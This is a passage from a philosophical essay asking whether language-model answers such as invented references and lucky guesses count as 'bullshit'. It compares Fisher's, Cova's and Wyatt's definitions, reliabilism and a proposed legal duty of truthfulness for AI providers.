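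Wyatt concedes that a more sophisticated process-based account might answer the first and third reasons. Fisher's account seems to be one. Her definition attributes no attitudes to the model and excludes checked answers. Tuning a model is different from checking its answers, so a tuned model can still bullshit on her definition. Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons therefore count against Hicks and his co-authors' account more than against process-based accounts in general.

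The referee report is still a problem for Fisher's definition. "The conclusion does not follow from the third premise" is true or false, and the draft's author wants to know which. If Claude produced that criticism without assessing it, her definition puts the report in the same class as the invented references. But this does the author little harm, because he can reread his third premise and see whether the criticism is sound. How the model arrived at its answer matters much more to someone who gets only a name, such as "Henri Morel".

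### Cova and the pompous menu

Gunkel and Coghlan list flaws but don't develop a definition that unites them. Cova (2024) offers one in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*. He describes a cartoon in which a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, but it is not false, and whoever wrote the menu was not indifferent to the facts. The writer would never have used that name for venison, and an experienced diner could guess what was coming. A student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet does much the same when he writes on his CV that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity".

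Cova concludes that bullshit is hot air. On his definition, a claim is bullshit if it meets two conditions:

1. Its author presents it as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or it looks like one at first sight.
2. A minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find it much less interesting.

For Cova, an interesting contribution answers a question that matters to the people involved, in a surprising or illuminating way. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms, can spot an obvious fallacy and knows what most people around her know. She looks more closely at a claim by working out what it means and then seeking easily accessible information about whether it is true, or at least reasonable. Cova sets the standard this low so that honest failures, such as a bold hypothesis that takes a colleague years to refute, don't count as bullshit.

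He also argues against process-based accounts with the example of John, who generally trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. In one case, John hears that homeopathy can cure cancer. In a parallel case, he hears that it does not work. He takes the same care in both cases, but it would be strange to call his second claim bullshit. Most people pass on most of what they know in this way. If careless acceptance were enough to make a claim bullshit, nearly everything they say would be bullshit, and nobody could recognise it by examining the claim.

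Cova's definition fits the invented articles well, since they seem impressive until the reader searches for them. It also covers fluent paragraphs that pass fact-checking because every sentence is true, but turn out to tell the reader nothing new.

Checking an answer against sources works less well for obscure facts. If the only record of the mayor is a scanned newspaper in a local archive, an inquirer who consults easily accessible sources will find no support for "Henri Morel", whether the name is right or the model invented it. A scientist can fairly be excused for a bold hypothesis that is hard to refute, because it was at least plausible given what she knew. The same excuse is far too generous to a model whose invented name takes a week in the archive to refute, because the model produces uncheckable names as easily as checkable ones.

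Dull errors may not count as bullshit either. Cova says that an unfaithful husband who claims to have had lunch with Bob from Accounting is lying without producing bullshit, because the alibi isn't meant to seem interesting. A wrong birthday in a short, flat sentence is not much more interesting than the alibi, though it can still do harm if someone copies it into a biography.

### Wyatt's simplification

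Wyatt proposed a shorter definition in July 2026, at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference in Hamilton, New Zealand. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This drops the requirement of interest and the imagined inquirer, so it covers the wrong birthday and the invented mayor. On this definition, the five nonexistent articles were bullshit because they did nothing for the search, but the referee's report was not, since it helped with the revision.

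On this view, the flaws that critics complain about make bullshit more likely, and sometimes certain. Wyatt's list of flaws includes being meaningless, trivial, irrelevant, vague, misleading, inaccurate or completely made up. A claim can also have too little support in the available evidence. These flaws all tend to keep the inquirer from making progress.

The word "none" is a problem even in Wyatt's own version of the restaurant example. Shane, a New Zealander who speaks little French, points at a dish on a menu in Nice and asks the waiter what it is. The waiter tells him about the Prince of the Seas, and Shane orders it and gets sardines. Wyatt counts the waiter's answer as bullshit because it furthers none of Shane's aims. But Shane does learn from it that the dish comes from the sea, which would be the most useful thing he could learn about the dish if he were allergic to fish. Cova requires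 only that the contribution be much less interesting than it seemed, which avoids this problem.

A similar problem arises if one of ChatGPT's five articles is real. The list as a whole then furthers the search a little, so by Wyatt's definition it would not be bullshit. He could apply the definition to each reference separately. That would give the right result for the list but would not solve the problem with the waiter example.

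Wyatt's definition also covers only assertions. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots assert nothing, no chatbot's answer can be bullshit in his sense, even if it is false. He could avoid this by borrowing Fisher's phrase and referring to propositional content that someone or something issues in reply to an inquiry.

### Four kinds of answer

The two approaches agree about many answers. The table classifies answers by whether anything assessed them, which is Fisher's question, and by whether they are true. It assumes that the user wants only the fact and that a false answer does not help her.

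| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessed** | "Berlin", after the system compared its draft with a current page. No fault on either approach. | "Bonn", after the system compared its draft with a page last revised in 1985. The fault is in the answer only. |
| **Unassessed** | "Henri Morel", a guess that happens to be right. The fault is in the process only. | "Lyon", from the bare loop. The fault is in both. |

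Defenders of process-based and output-based accounts disagree about the answers "Henri Morel" and "Bonn". Defenders of process-based accounts have to explain what is wrong with a correct name, while their opponents have to explain why a wrong answer reached carefully is worse than a correct one reached by luck.

### What is wrong with a lucky truth

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski raises a related problem by pointing out that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, even though such a machine is worth having because it makes good espresso. Similarly, if the user wanted the mayor's name and now has it, it is hard to see how a more reliable process would have made that answer better for her.

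One reply is that the model exposed her to a risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still driven badly. If a hospital discovers that a chatbot guessed a drug dose and happened to be right, it has good reason to stop using the chatbot, even though the patient is fine. This reply fits Fisher's position because it faults what the system did rather than its answer. But the fault then varies with the size of the risk, which is close to zero when a good model answers "Paris".

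Another reply is that the user does not know who the mayor was. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The man has a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that he knows it, because he is right by luck. Alvin Goldman's reliabilism helps to explain why. It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Reading a stopped clock is not such a process, and neither is reading the names of provincial mayors from a model that makes most of them up.

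If luck is the problem, though, Fisher's definition fails to separate lucky answers from reliable ones. A good model names capitals about as reliably as a geography teacher does. By Goldman's standard, a user who learns from the bare loop that Paris is the capital of France may well have a justified belief, although nothing assessed the answer. Fisher writes that true outputs appear to be "mere accidental by-products" of how the system works. That fits the correct guess about the mayor but not "Paris", which the model would have given in almost any run.

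Assessment is one way to make answers reliable, but it is not the only one, and it can fail when the sources are poor. A process-based account would therefore be more convincing if it counted a process as defective when it is unreliable for the kind of question at hand. Under that account, the guess about the mayor would be defective but the answer "Paris" would not. A system that checked every draft against poor sources could also count as defective, whereas Fisher would accept it.

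Cova also objects that process-based accounts cannot explain what is wrong with bullshit itself, only what is wrong with the people who produce it. Fisher can accept this because she makes no claim about the product, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater cannot accept it because they call the true sentence bullshit. Frankfurt's comparison with a counterfeit, whose fault lies in how somebody made it, does not help them much. A perfect counterfeit banknote cheats whoever accepts it because only the issuing bank can make a real one, whereas a true sentence about Paris is genuine no matter who or what produced it.

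### Why a careful error might be worse

Under Wyatt's definition, "Bonn" is bullshit but "Henri Morel" is not. This is a reasonable way to judge the answers themselves, because someone booking a trip to see Germany's parliament needs the right city more than she needs evidence that the system checked its answer.

Whether a single answer is correct is a bad guide to which system a user should choose next. Suppose the system that answered "Bonn" compares each draft with a source and gets 95 of 100 questions right, while the one that named Morel guesses and gets 10 right. A user who saw only these two answers would choose the guesser. A defender of the output-based approach can reply that she should look at many answers from each system, and that the first would then look far better. This is a good reply, but she would then be measuring each system's reliability, which is a fact about the process.

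A wrong answer from a careful process can also show the developer what to repair, which a correct guess can't. If the system cites the old page behind "Bonn", the developer can replace that page and correct every other answer that relied on it. On a strict reading of Wyatt's definition, an answer with this citation might not be bullshit, since it would further the inquiry by showing where to look next.

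Cova can excuse careful errors that only an expert could expose. He cannot excuse "Bonn" this way, because anyone can look up the current capital of Germany in a few seconds. He might instead argue that an ordinary wrong answer about a capital was never interesting enough to be bullshit, but that would also excuse "Lyon".

Cova uses both approaches. He defines bullshit by the output and bullshitting by the speaker, who cares more about the impression he makes than about any particular claim and is aware that he has no good reason to think the impression warranted. On this view, pseudo-experts who memorise a few correct facts to impress an audience are bullshitting without producing bullshit. The combination is attractive when applied to people, but applying his definition of bullshitting to a chatbot raises the familiar problem of whether the system can care about or be aware of anything.

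### Processes that fail more often than not

To avoid this problem, Wyatt defines bullshitting by its results. He calls a process bullshit-conducive if it produces bullshit more often than not, and says that anything is bullshitting while it executes such a process. His examples are speculating about a subject one knows little about, drafting an insincere diversity statement for a job application, and writing the script for a car commercial. The definition allows exceptions, so a system can bullshit without producing bullshit on a given occasion, and can produce some bullshit without bullshitting.

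Although Wyatt calls this definition output-based, it is close to reliabilism, because it evaluates a process by its success rate. Fisher instead looks at the steps in the process. A chatbot that checked all its answers against poor sources and got 60 per cent of them wrong would be bullshitting on Wyatt's account but not on Fisher's.

The threshold is much too lenient. Under it, a model that invented 40 per cent of its answers would not be bullshitting, since most of its answers would be fine. Yet if its errors were independent, a user who asked five questions would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one invented answer. Wyatt could lower the threshold, but no single figure would suit every use. Most people would tolerate one wrong answer in twenty from a pub quiz machine, but nobody would accept that rate for drug doses.

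The result also depends on which questions one counts. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49 per cent of all questions, just below the threshold. It was wrong on about 56 per cent of the questions it answered in full, so by that measure it was bullshitting.

A larger difficulty is deciding what the process is. Suppose a model answers 900 questions about well-known facts and gets 99 per cent right, then answers 100 questions about provincial mayors and gets 10 per cent right. It has answered 901 of 1,000 questions correctly, so its process is reliable if we define it as answering questions in general, but very unreliable if we define it as answering questions about provincial mayors. A reply about a mayor belongs to both processes, so it counts as bullshitting under the second definition but not the first. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it also affects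 reliabilism.

Wyatt's remarks about bullshitters suggest a partial solution, because he ties that label to particular contexts. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles from 2000 to 2025 and taught to answer every question. A user asks it when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. In that context, the model is disposed to produce bullshit. It would not be if its developers had trained it on a large collection of texts about early American history and taught it to answer only when it had the information.

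If Wyatt applied the same restriction to bullshitting, he could say that the model in the example bullshits about mayors but not about capitals. Someone would still have to decide how narrow each context should be. "Questions about French mayors" seems about right, but if the context shrinks to "questions about the mayor of this town in 1931", a model that always gives the same name is right either every time or never, so the lucky guess would count as the product of a perfectly reliable process.

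### A legal duty to tell the truth

Lawyers face a similar choice. A person can be liable for failing to take reasonable care, or for a harmful product regardless of how carefully it was made. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a new duty for companies that provide language models.

Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious inventions than about what they call careless speech, which is output that sounds plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. For instance, a chatbot might present one school's explanation of the First World War as settled history. A single such answer does little harm, and most readers would not notice the problem. But Wachter and colleagues think the harm accumulates, as many small distortions degrade science, education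 and the knowledge that people in a democracy share.

This kind of harm is hard to identify by judging answers one at a time. The one-sided history lesson is not bullshit on Wyatt's definition, because it furthers a pupil's inquiry to some extent by giving her the dates and one serious explanation. The problem becomes visible only when millions of pupils get the same lesson.

Wachter and colleagues describe language models as "incidental truth tellers", whose true responses are an accident of probability and human feedback. Like Fisher's similar phrase, this description is too strong for well-documented facts. Wachter and colleagues also deny that models have any internal conception of confidence, but the signals for unfamiliar names are evidence against this as a general claim.

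They surveyed European Union law as it stood in 2024 and found few duties to tell the truth. These mostly applied to particular sectors, professions or state institutions, and tended to be vague. The most promising precedent came from Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice found Google liable for defamation over its autocomplete suggestions. Autocomplete closely resembles a language model, since both continue a user's text with words the software selects.

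The precedent differs from the proposed duty because a defamation claim concerns a particular statement about a particular person, so the court has to examine the output. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose concerns how companies build their systems. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth" and revise their design goals to emphasise plural and representative sources, and the public would have a say through open, democratic processes. Presumably, a provider that took these steps would not be in breach just because its chatbot answered "Bonn", and one that took none of them would be in breach even when all its answers were true.

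A duty of this kind is easier to defend than a legal requirement that every answer be true. Wachter and colleagues accept that removing all hallucinations and half-truths before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to check answers against, which does not exist. For the same reason, their own standard of ground truth is hard to apply to disputed questions. Requiring plural sources makes sense for a question about the causes of a war, but it would be useless or worse for one about the capital of France, because a model that mentioned Lyon as a minority view would be less truthful than one that just answered "Paris".

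### What each diagnosis recommends

If the defect lies in the answer, the remedy is to find bad answers and correct or remove them. Fact-checkers can compare claims with sources, users can report errors, and editors can strike invented references from a manuscript without knowing whether a program wrote them. None of this requires understanding what goes on inside a network. Such remedies can also address flaws other than falsity. Cova suggests that people might fight bullshit by learning to "collectively rehabilitate being boring", and for chatbots this could mean rewarding short, plain answers over impressive ones. But these remedies depend on someone noticing the flaw, so they do little for a user who receives a wrong name that nobody can easily check.

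If the defect lies in the process, developers should add checks before the answer appears, as Fisher recommends, and tell users when no check took place. This protects users who could not have spotted the error themselves, but the checks take time and computation even when the answer was already right.

If the defect is unreliability, developers can concentrate on the questions where the process fails. In the example of 1,000 questions, the model got 9 of the 900 familiar ones wrong and 90 of the 100 about mayors. Checking every answer would take 1,000 searches, while checking only the answers about mayors would take 100 and cover 90 of the 99 errors. If a search found nothing, the system could decline to answer. But someone has to know in advance that the model is unreliable about mayors, and the only way to learn this is to grade many answers for truth, so even a remedy that changes the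 process relies on judging outputs.

A developer cannot tell from the word "bullshit" which of these remedies to use. Routledge argues for memorable concepts that pick out specific types of problematic output or use, instead of blanket moral judgements. "Invented reference", "outdated source" and "unchecked dose" are less memorable, but a developer can infer a repair from each. Someone who calls both "Bonn" and the invented mayor bullshit still has to work out that the first system needs a newer page and the second needs to search or decline to answer.
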